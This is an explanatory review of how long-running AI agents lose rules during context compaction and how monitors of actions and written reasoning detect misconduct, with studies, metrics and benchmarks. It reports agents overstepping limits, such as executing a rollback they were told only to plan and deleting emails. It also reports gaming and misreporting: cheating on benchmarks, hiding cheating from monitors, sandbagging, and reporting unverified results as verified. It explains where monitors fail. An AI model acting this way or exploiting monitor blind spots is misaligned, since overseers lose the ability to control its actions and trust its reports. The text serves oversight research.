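To test whether compaction itself caused harm, the researchers compacted the history in four of these tasks but kept the rules in the summary. The rate was again 0%, compared with 87% when the summary omitted the rules. The 87% comes from runs already included in the 62%, restricted to the four tasks with the highest rates, so it does not show a stronger effect. Because the researchers removed the rules on purpose, the study shows what happens after a rule disappears, but not how often summarisers lose one.

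In one task, the operator told Hy4-preview to prepare a plan to roll back a failed software release, but not to carry it out. The model also had to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check failed, which it did. When a summary of the history omitted these rules, listed recovering the service as the objective, and mentioned that a direct rollback was available, the model carried out the rollback. When the rules were added to the same summary, the model asked the release owner for permission.

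The first summary dropped a prohibition and also turned a request for a plan into a goal of fixing the service. Similarly, in one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, a request to suggest emails to delete became a task of deleting them. After such a change, the agent may be following its summary exactly.

### Which compactions do the damage

A long run can contain many compactions, and its final result doesn't show which one caused a failure. Two studies therefore restored agents to the moment of a compaction and let them continue either with the history they had before it or with the new summary.

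*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) did this at 590 compactions, using MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld, a set of simulated applications that an agent operates through code. It ran 4,640 continuations of up to five actions. Agents with the summary took more actions that ended in an error, from the first action onward. They also repeated earlier calls more often and seemed to have lost track of where they were in the task.

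A second study by the same group, published in September, ran the continuations to the end of the task. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, measured the harm from each compaction as

harm = success rate with the earlier context − success rate with the new summary

They turned off further compaction during the continuations, so each measurement isolates the effect of one summary, and on average the harms in a run add up to the total loss from compaction. This avoids the double counting that can occur when researchers undo steps one at a time.

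The researchers tested 197 compactions from 82 AppWorld runs, with nine continuations from the history before each compaction and nine from the summary. Only 11 compactions lowered the success rate by more than 0.5. With so few continuations, chance could produce about three such drops even if no summary did any harm, so most of the 11 are probably real. The summary made the agent take more steps in 151 cases, but added more than five steps in only 12. On two other benchmarks, severe harm was also concentrated in a few compactions.

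Whether a run succeeded was a poor guide to which compactions did harm. Of the 67 compactions in failed runs, 43 left the chance of success unchanged, while 27 of the 130 in successful runs lowered it.

Both studies measured how well agents did their tasks, not whether they broke rules. An AppWorld agent can look up a lost fact again, but it can't recover an instruction that existed only in the conversation. The same method would work for rules if researchers counted violations instead of successes.

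### What a monitor can still see

None of these studies tested a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning during the run, so the consequences for monitoring are an inference. An agent that has lost a rule has no reason to mention the rule or to hide breaking it. In three cases that Ying and colleagues examined closely, the agents' status messages gave no sign that a rule was missing. A monitor that reads only the summary and the reasoning would be missing the rule too.

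A monitor that has the rules may do much better. Ying and colleagues gave another model the original instructions, the authorisation policy, the complete run and the final state. In all 600 runs outside the first experiment, it agreed with the simulator on whether a violation had occurred. But it reviewed each run only after the run had ended. To measure how much the missing rule matters, someone would have to give the same model only the context the agent had after compaction.

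A monitor could also inspect the summary before the agent acts on it. Salle and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to check whether summaries still contained the ProgramBench rules, and its labels closely matched those of a person who labelled 110 of them. In most of its errors, it marked a rule as present that the person marked as missing, so this kind of check would miss some lost rules. The check also requires a readable summary, which Codex users don't get.

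A rule's absence from the summary doesn't prove that the agent broke it in good faith. Salle and colleagues found that cheating in their ProgramBench runs began before the first compaction, so dropping the rules from a summary could not have caused it. They suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to include that rule in the summary. An investigator would need the log from before the compaction to tell whether the agent was already breaking the rule or broke it only after the summary dropped it.

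### Pinning the rules

The most direct remedy is what Chen calls constraint pinning, in which the harness stores each rule separately from the text being summarised and adds it word for word to the context after every compaction. The pinned text took about 47 tokens and reduced violations after ordinary compaction from 30% to 0%. It did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

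The harness first has to recognise what counts as a rule. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any rules to a list. The list captured 90–95% of the rules they had inserted. However, a harness that reads only user messages would miss rules in documents or tool results. Chen's method also needs a rule the harness can quote, so it doesn't cover expectations that nobody stated. And if the user withdraws a rule, the harness has to remove it from the list.

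An agent can also break a rule that is in its context. Wang and colleagues found that the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the first message after compaction repeated the instruction not to act. In Chen's tests, a forged operator message cancelling the pinned rules led to violations in 17% of cases, and labelling the rules as impossible to override only reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that operators need a separate channel for changing rules, because a model can't reliably tell real authority from a claim of authority in its context.

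Pinning the rule also helps only if the summary caused the problem. In the chair example, which uses invented probabilities, the unchecked order was already almost certain before the summary dropped the rule.

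## What monitors of actions and written reasoning catch

A harness that stores the two-supplier rule separately can pass it to a monitor as well as to the agent, so the monitor can have the rule at step 9 even if the agent has lost it. Whether the monitor catches the unchecked order depends on what else it reads and what its designers built it to look for.

### How a reasoning monitor works

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually another language model with instructions of its own. Someone building one for the purchasing agent would have to:

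1. Define the property to detect, such as "the agent is ordering without having compared two suppliers".
2. Choose what the monitor reads.
3. Choose the form of its answer, which can be a yes or no, or a score that counts as a flag above some threshold.
4. Decide what happens after a flag.

*Astra is hard to monitor* describes three monitors that OpenAI tested on GPT-6 Astra. One reads the model's inputs and its chain of thought. Another reads the inputs, tool calls, tool results and outputs, but no reasoning. The third, the full-context monitor, reads both the reasoning and the actions, and OpenAI runs it whenever Astra uses tools for customers. Inside the company, a similar system alerts staff, who can stop the work.

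Monitors in experiments are sometimes given less information. In *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), the monitor read the reasoning and some context about the task but not the final answer, so it could not work backwards from the answer.

### Hits and false alarms

Suppose the purchasing agent completes 1,000 runs and breaks the two-supplier rule in 50 of them. A monitor flags 40 of those 50 runs and 95 of the 950 in which the agent followed the rule.

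hit rate = 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80

false-alarm rate = 95 ÷ 950 = 0.10

OpenAI's metric, called g-mean², multiplies the hit rate by the share of innocent runs that the monitor correctly leaves alone, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

g-mean² = hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags every run or no runs scores 0. A monitor that flags runs at random scores at most 0.25, when it flags half of them.

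The metric treats misses and false alarms alike. A monitor with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 also scores 0.72, but it would raise 190 false alarms here instead of 95. The metric also doesn't account for how common the misconduct is. In the example, 30% of the original monitor's flags (40 of 135) are correct. If the agent broke the rule in only 5 runs out of 1,000, that monitor would catch 4 of them and raise about 100 false alarms. Its score would still be 0.72, but only 4% of its flags would be correct.

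### Three kinds of test

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments between them. They cover ordinary problem-solving, flattery of the user, bias, and misconduct such as cheating and lying. Each evaluation belongs to one of three kinds:

| Kind of test | How it works | A version for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Researchers change something in the model's input that alters its behaviour, and the monitor has to find evidence of that influence | Move Northgate to the top of the supplier list and ask whether the list's order influenced the choice |
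| Process | Experts list the few ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took | Ask which of two price lists the agent used to calculate the total |
| Outcome-property | Researchers can reliably check some property of the result, and the monitor has to predict it | Ask whether the order broke the two-supplier rule |

Outcome tests are the simplest to score, because every run has a known answer. In an intervention test, nobody knows which individual orders the change caused, since some runs would have ended with Northgate anyway. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, therefore run each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and compute

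total effect = P(outcome with the change) − P(outcome without it)

R = total effect ÷ P(outcome with the change)

R estimates the smallest share of the outcomes that the change must have caused. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the hit rate as

hit rate = min(share of outcomes the monitor attributes to the change ÷ R, 1)

Suppose the agent orders from Northgate in 24 of 30 runs when Northgate is first on the list, and in 15 of 30 when it is last. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and R is 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375, or 9 of the 24 orders. If the monitor attributes 6 of the 24 to Northgate's position on the list, its hit rate is 0.25 ÷ 0.375 = 0.67. The full score also accounts for false alarms.

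The monitor would get a perfect hit rate for flagging any nine of the 24 orders, even the wrong nine. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) raises the underlying problem. The score uses observed outcomes, but the change caused an outcome only if that outcome would not have happened without the change.

Chance can also distort the score. If the list's order had no effect, 30 runs of each kind would still show a positive effect almost half the time, and the monitor would lose points for failing to detect a nonexistent influence. OpenAI's original tests kept all such cases. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 runs in each group to decide whether an effect is large enough to count, and the other 12 to score the monitor. Using the same runs for both would favour problems where chance had exaggerated the effect.

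This correction overturned one of the original findings, that monitorability fell late in a training run in a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, so there was little left to detect. From about training step 600, fewer than 10% of the problems showed a reliable effect, which Guan and colleagues consider too few to report.

The stricter rule also excludes weak influences. With 18 runs in each group, the effect of 0.30 in the chair example would barely qualify.

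### What OpenAI found in 2025

OpenAI concluded that most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that read only actions and final outputs. Monitorability was very low, however, on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

Monitors that read the reasoning have an advantage partly because intervention and process tests require them to identify why a model gave an answer or how it reached it, which the answer alone often can't show. The advantage may be smaller for a monitor that only has to stop harmful actions, since many of these are visible in the tool call.

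Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint meaningfully. These questions helped most when the model had originally reasoned little. A monitor that read the model's new reasoning gained more than one that read only its new answer, so the models disclosed more in their reasoning than in their replies. An operator could ask such questions only about suspicious runs.

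Larger models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models monitored better when they reasoned for longer. In a test on o4-mini, extra reasoning helped the monitor more when it could read o4-mini's chain of thought.

**Reinforcement learning** makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a reward. In two large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI notes that two runs are a small sample and that much larger runs might have a different effect.

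**Model size.** Larger models can do more without writing, which might make them harder to monitor. To test this, OpenAI trained a series of models, varying the computation used in initial training by up to a factor of about 100. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a large one that reasoned briefly in ability, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of ability a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them did not fit the trend.

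### Measurements on 2026 models

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol for most output lengths, even when the monitor could read everything. Astra writes less reasoning, which gives a monitor less evidence, but the gap at similar lengths indicates that brevity is only part of the cause.

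*Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the decline was concentrated in tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, while some scores remained almost perfect or close to Sol's. Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on earlier models, so the decline matters most for properties that actions don't reveal, such as whether a model is underperforming on purpose.

OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about the content or style of its reasoning. Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with more control over its reasoning could in principle keep more out of it. But across the 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relationship between controllability and monitorability depended on the instruction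 and the monitoring test, so these figures are only indirect evidence about monitoring.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes of changes in monitorability using two proxies, controllability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Models that got better at predicting text during initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor.

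Tomek Korbak, who was at OpenAI when it released Astra, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence and ruled out architecture and direct training on the reasoning as causes. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater intelligence probably doesn't explain all of the decline, because it was larger than earlier trends predicted. The paper also notes that OpenAI reported in March that reinforcement learning reduces controllability, the opposite of what the later results suggest.

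A new design does not always make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* found that DiffusionGemma, which refines blocks of text over many passes, was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, although it wrote less reasoning. Its reasoning may have stayed readable because the responses in these tests were spread over many blocks, which the model still wrote one after another.

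Outsiders can run only some of these comparisons, because many companies hide the full chain of thought. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used OpenAI's released tests to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model chosen partly because its full reasoning is available.

### How training can weaken the link

Korbak and colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring a new and fragile opportunity in 2025. They saw an opportunity because models reason in human language, so a monitor can catch some misconduct, though it will miss some. They considered it fragile because changes in training or architecture could make the reasoning less informative, and they asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

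Reinforcement learning can weaken the link between reasoning and behaviour when it rewards both the result and the wording of the reasoning, and these rewards conflict. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward when its program passes the tests, but loses part of it when a monitor finds reasoning about cheating. If cheating is the easiest way to pass, the agent gets the most reward by cheating without writing about it.

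A reward for writing in capital letters would not conflict in this way, since the agent could still describe its cheating in capitals. Some rewards can even help, such as a reward for sound reasoning steps, because the same text can earn the reward and lead to a better result.

A developer can therefore predict the effect of a reward before training starts. Researchers tested such predictions in 2026 on two tasks, tracking coin flips and planting backdoors in code. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and otherwise stayed high. One conflicting reward was just a penalty for length, which led the model to abbreviate its notes on the coins until a reader could no longer tell what they meant. A developer who only wants to save computation could cause the same problem.

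Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn from, which may explain why some earlier experiments showed no loss of monitorability. The predictions assume that the reasoning is informative to begin with and that the model needs it for the task. They do not cover influences the model never had to write down, such as the order of a supplier list.

A developer can train on a model's reasoning by mistake even when it tries not to. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct pressure on chains of thought, but the company discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that the evidence removed about 80%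 of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

OpenAI suggests that a model rewarded only for its results, not its written reasoning, may still learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low rewards.

### Which choices such a monitor can cover

The table assumes a monitor that checks each step as it happens and receives the reasoning, the actions and the tool results.

| Where the choice falls | What the monitor can catch | What it can miss |
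|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | A harmful action, or a plan that the model goes on to write | A choice that leads to ordinary-looking reasoning and an ordinary-looking action |
| Partway through the reasoning | The options under discussion and any stated decision | The moment the preference settled, which may come hundreds of tokens before the statement |
| An influence the model doesn't mention | Sometimes, biased arguments | The influence itself, if every sentence is true and plausible |
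| An earlier step | A bad plan, when the agent writes it | A harmless-looking step that makes a later mistake likely |
| Retrieval or memory | Suspicious text in a search result or saved note | Results the search left out, and the reason an earlier session saved the note |
| A summary of the history | A broken rule, if the monitor has the original instructions | A broken rule, if the monitor has only the summary |

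Monitors of actions and written reasoning are best at catching harmful plans that a model has to work out in writing, and worst at catching simple choices, such as which supplier to open first.

A model's written reasoning may omit something important even when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases where a monitor failed to identify the key factors behind an answer, on tasks where the model could not reach the answer without written reasoning.

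A monitor that sees only actions covers less, but it doesn't depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. If it has the two-supplier rule and a record of the searches, it can count the catalogues the agent opened before ordering. It can check many rules about permissions, spending limits and recipients in a similar way, but it is much less useful for rules about motives.

### How much safety rests on monitoring

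Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on evidence including alignment tests, automated monitoring of the models' use inside the company, and limits on what the models can do covertly. One of its main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report expresses less confidence in the company's safeguards against severe, widespread, undetected misalignment, which it calls only "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm.

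Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

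Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their judgement applies to the models of that summer, and any argument that relies on a model's limited capability has to be made again for each more capable model. If that argument stops holding, monitoring may not compensate, because OpenAI expects the same gains in capability to make written reasoning less informative.

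## Monitors that read the whole run

A monitor that judges one action at a time would probably approve the chair order at step 9, because the price is within budget and Northgate is on the approved list. A monitor has to check all the earlier steps to notice that the agent never opened a second catalogue.

Evidence of a mistake often appears in a run well before the damage does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 68 (72%) of the failed runs it examined, a message or tool result had contradicted the mistake before its effects showed. The agents acted on the contradiction in only 7 of these runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent noted that some distances were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified.

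Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how much a monitor gains from reading every step. Mohammadi copied correct runs of a customer-support agent and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that read only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often. When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But the extra information helps only if the monitor can use it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model given the same material flagged every correct run.

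A monitor that reads whole runs can point a user to the choices worth checking, forecast a harmful action before the agent takes it, or detect that the agent left something undone. Researchers published a benchmark for each of these tasks in 2026.

### Finding the choice a user should check

AgentMonBench, which *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* introduced in October 2026, has three parts with 100 examples each, all from software work:

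- In SpecGAP, the researchers delete about five requirements from a task description and leave the finished code alone. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer covers, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
- In SilentSwap, the description stays complete, but the researchers change five behaviours in the code. They might replace exact matching with similarity in meaning, for example. The project's existing tests still pass.
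- In FeedbackTrace, the monitor reads a real coding session that stops just before the user objected to something the agent had done. It has to name the choice that the agent should have raised with the user, and cite the evidence.

Only FeedbackTrace contains runs. The other two parts test whether a monitor can recognise choices from the code that an agent might leave behind.

The researchers produced the correct answers differently for each part. For SpecGAP, models matched each deleted requirement to the code in two independent ways, and a person chose or rewrote the match. For SilentSwap, each change had its own test, which passed without the change and failed with it, regardless of the other four changes. For FeedbackTrace, the user's objection showed where the choice was, but the answer could cite only evidence from before the objection, and the researchers kept only sessions with one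 such choice. Two human reviewers agreed on 92–94% of the answers in each part.

The table gives the scores of eight monitors, from 0 to 1. The first figure in each cell is for the original material, and the second is for the same material organised into an evidence graph.

| Monitor | SpecGAP: missing requirements identified | SilentSwap: changed lines located | FeedbackTrace: choice identified | FeedbackTrace: evidence found |
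|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.25 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.42 / 0.62 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 / 0.51 | 0.46 / 0.67 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.38 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.38 / 0.37 | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.54 / 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.34 / 0.37 |
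| Kimi K3 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.68 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.56 / 0.71 | 0.44 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.57 |

The graph helped in most cases, but no monitor scored above 0.52 at identifying the choice in real sessions. The researchers ran all eight models with reasoning off or set to low, so the models may be capable of better results.

### How the evidence graph works

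Ordinary programs build the graph without calling a model. For a recorded run, they take four steps:

1. Cut the run into pieces of evidence. Each paragraph the agent wrote is one piece, and so is each tool call together with its result. Every piece keeps its original text and its place in the run.
2. Group the pieces that belong to the same user request. Each group sets out what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported.
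3. Collect the groups into tasks, and record explicit links between tasks, such as one task citing another.
4. Print the tasks in order as text, with labels that separate the current task from earlier ones.

The monitor reads this text, names the choice and cites one or two pieces of evidence. For code, each group contains a condition, an operation and a result, and the links show which functions call each other or pass data along. If the monitor opens a file, the program adds the functions directly connected to its relevant parts.

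The manager in the chair example made only one request, so the programs would probably put the whole run into one group, and the graph would add little. The graph should help more in a session with dozens of requests, where an early instruction may govern a much later action. In FeedbackTrace, three monitors found the evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions, which had a median length of about 9,000 tokens. In the longest third, with a median of about 86,000 tokens, they found it in 42% of sessions without the graph and 53% with it.

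### Finding evidence without understanding it

A monitor can find the right evidence and still misjudge the choice. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Sol became much better at locating changed code, but its score for explaining the changes stayed at 0.60. In real sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra found the evidence slightly more often but got no better at identifying the choice.

Three of the monitors usually had the relevant code in view when they failed. This was true of 69–81% of failures in SpecGAP and SilentSwap, where a monitor decides which files to open. It was true of 100% in FeedbackTrace, but that figure is less informative because the monitor receives the entire session. In the purchasing run, a monitor might cite the search of Northgate's catalogue and describe it as routine research, without recognising that the agent should have run a second search for the manager.

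Every FeedbackTrace session contains a choice to find, but real sessions may not. In a separate test, half of the sessions had nothing that the agent needed to raise. With the graph, GLM-5.3 raised an alarm in 54% of the sessions that warranted one and 16% of those that did not, while Luna raised one in 94% and 84%, respectively. These rates give GLM-5.3 a g-mean² score of 0.45 and Luna 0.15. Without the graph, GLM-5.3 scored 0.29, little better than flagging sessions at random.

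The researchers then connected the graph to Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, Codex chose a new classifier because accuracy had risen from 71.67% to 75.00%. With the graph and a set of review instructions, Codex traced the new training examples to their sources, found that 8 of the 80 were derived from the validation data it was using to measure accuracy, and kept the old classifier. The graph's own contribution is unclear, because Codex did each task only once with the review system and once without, and the instructions told it when to review and what to look for.

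### Forecasting a harmful action

*PreAct-Bench* (June 2026) tests whether a monitor can predict a harmful action from harmless-looking preparation. It contains 1,000 runs in pairs, one ethical and one unethical run of the same task. In one unethical run, an agent that manages PhD admissions publishes criteria, revises the scoring weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Each step is defensible, but together they prepare for admitting candidates chosen in advance.

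The researchers cut each unethical run just before its first openly unethical step and asked the monitor how the run would end. They also tested shorter openings. The score is

PFF(p) = F1 when the monitor reads the first p% of the steps before the cut

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate ÷ (precision + hit rate)

PFF stands for Prefix Foresight F1. Precision is the share of the monitor's flags that are correct. A monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a hit rate of 1, so it scores 0.67. The table shows averages over five subject areas.

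| Monitor | PFF(100) | PFF(40) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.91 | Not reported |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3Guard safety classifiers | 0.18–0.26 | 0.04–0.15 |

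Most of the models that did well with all the preparatory steps failed when they had only the first 40% (two steps in a run with five). GPT-5-mini is the main exception, but it wrote the runs, so its score may reflect familiarity with its own style. GPT-4o did better with fewer steps to read, which is hard to explain as foresight.

The researchers collected human judgements on a fifth of the runs and removed annotators whose F1 was below 0.3, which somewhat inflates the human score. The remaining annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

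Reasoning made Qwen3-30B worse, lowering its PFF(100) from 0.80 to 0.59. The share of unethical runs it missed rose from 27% to 52%. GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind such misses, and the most common problems were trusting anything that followed a formal procedure and judging each step in isolation, which loses the advantage of reading the whole run.

The benchmark's even split also understates the share of flags that would be false alarms if unethical runs were less common. If 8% of runs were unethical, only 35% of Gemma3-27B's flags would be correct. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in the same comparison but missed 31% of the unethical runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports a similar problem with monitors that look for failed tasks, and recommends using them to rank runs for human review, not to replace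 that review.

All the runs are synthetic, with 5 to 10 steps, and each has one fixed ending. A real agent might continue the same opening in different ways, so the correct forecast is a probability. In the invented figures for the chairs, a monitor that has read the run up to the catalogue search should assign a probability of 0.88 to an unchecked Northgate order. Researchers could test such forecasts by resampling the agent from that point. Some forecasters are trained on real runs. PrefixGuard, for example, learns to predict task failure from how earlier runs ended, according to *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*.

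### Noticing what the agent left undone

If the purchasing agent considers opening a second catalogue but decides not to, it makes no tool call, so the action log is the same as if the agent had never thought of a second supplier. The decision appears in the chain of thought only if the model wrote it down.

An omission is therefore harder to establish than a forbidden action:

- forbidden action: at least one step contains an action that the rules prohibit
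- omission: no step before the deadline contains an action that the rules require

A single log entry can prove that an agent took a forbidden action, but proving an omission requires every entry, a statement of what the agent had to do, and a deadline. At step 4, the purchasing agent could still have opened another catalogue. It broke the rule only when it placed the order, because the manager wanted the comparison done before ordering.

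In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied omissions by coding agents in October 2026. They use "obligation" to mean a safety-critical action that the agent must take. In one run, an agent added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The tests passed and the agent stopped, but it had not made the server reject expired sessions, so anyone with an old login cookie could still get in.

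Feng and colleagues first looked at runs in which GLM-5.3 had written working code. They found unmet obligations in 56.9% of the runs and forbidden actions in 30.0%. Some runs had both, but about half of all the runs were unsafe without any forbidden action. Whether a failure counts as an unmet obligation or a forbidden action depends partly on how it is described, though, since leaving out the expiry check can also be described as writing an insecure login.

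They then built a benchmark from 240 real agent runs. Half ended with unmet obligations, an average of 2.83 per run, and half with none. Among 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8 found the largest share of the obligations, at 49.0%. It noticed that something was missing in 93% of the runs with omissions but listed exactly the right obligations in only 9%. Three models built as safety classifiers found at most 5.6% of the obligations, probably because their training focused on forbidden content and actions.

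Omissions were harder to find when the agent took more actions after the obligation arose, and when a run had more obligations. Five models found an average of 42.8% of the obligations in runs where the earliest one arose within the last four actions, and 25.5% in runs where more than sixteen actions followed it. They found 58.3% in runs with one obligation and 23.6% in runs with five.

Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40,000 invented runs with known omissions. On the benchmark, it found 57.5% of the obligations and listed exactly the right ones in 21.7% of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol generated the training data, drafted the benchmark's labels and judged the answers. Two engineers corrected the labels, but using the same model for all three tasks may still have favoured the trained model.

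The trained model also helped a coding agent avoid omissions. Once per task, when the agent first tried to finish, the monitor listed apparent omissions, and the agent could then keep working. The share of tasks that ended with working and safe code rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, compared with 8.1% when the agent only received a reminder to recheck its work. A check at the end works for code that nobody has released yet, but for the chairs it would have to come before the payment.

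### Long runs and false alarms

Long runs can make a monitor suspicious of harmless behaviour. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, on runs in which an agent reads a user's emails and pays her debts. They lengthened the runs with extra email and file searches and made harmless and malicious versions, which differed only in the violation. The monitors rated each run from 1 to 5 for suspicion, and the researchers computed

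suspicion gap = average score of malicious runs − average score of harmless runs

In runs of more than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors could give harmless runs higher scores than malicious ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the scores of malicious and harmless runs had almost disappeared by 50,000 tokens. At that length, a threshold low enough to catch most malicious runs would probably also flag many harmless ones.

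Splitting the monitoring between two models restored a gap of more than 1.5 for most kinds of violation. One model extracted the relevant facts into a short ledger, and the other judged only the ledger. But the first model's instructions were specific to each kind of violation, whereas the standard monitor had to look for anything suspicious, so part of the improvement may come from being told what to look for. The padding was also artificial, and newer models may handle long runs better.

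A monitor that associates longer runs with failure may score well on a benchmark. Naagarajan and Streif found that failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, and that annotators usually label the last step as the decisive one. A rule that always picked the last step matched 67–96% of the labels. The rule did little better than chance on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step.

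### What a single run cannot show

A monitor cannot determine some facts about an agent from one run, however carefully it reads. Whether Northgate's place at the top of the supplier list influenced the purchase depends on what the agent would have done with a different list, and the log contains only one list.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates the limit. Suppose P₁ is the distribution of runs from an agent with some property, such as favouring the first supplier, and P₀ is the distribution from an agent without it. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the runs from P₁ that the monitor flags and the runs from P₀ that it clears. For any monitor that reads one run,

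balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to the same set of runs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no runs in common. Suppose the biased agent orders from Northgate in 80% of runs and the unbiased agent in 50%, and their logs otherwise look the same. TV is then 0.30, so even a perfect reader could reach a balanced accuracy of at most 0.65.

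Xu tested nine models against this limit, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, by asking them to detect whether an assistant had shown one customer another customer's data. When the wrong value looked as plausible as the right one, the models scored about 50%, the best possible result. When the value was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address, the run revealed the error. A 20-line program scored 100% in these cases, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Telling the models what to check raised their average by about 25 percentage points.

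Detecting the plausible leaks requires running the system again. Models that only reasoned about a hypothetical second run stayed at chance, while a real second run and a rule for comparing the two raised the average to 90.0%. Agents behave differently from run to run, so a single difference may be random variation. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs.

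The monitor also has to be told which part of the output to compare. Comparing only the requested field caught 99.7% of the leaks in that field but only 1.4% of the leaks elsewhere in the response. Comparing the whole response caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of the clean responses.

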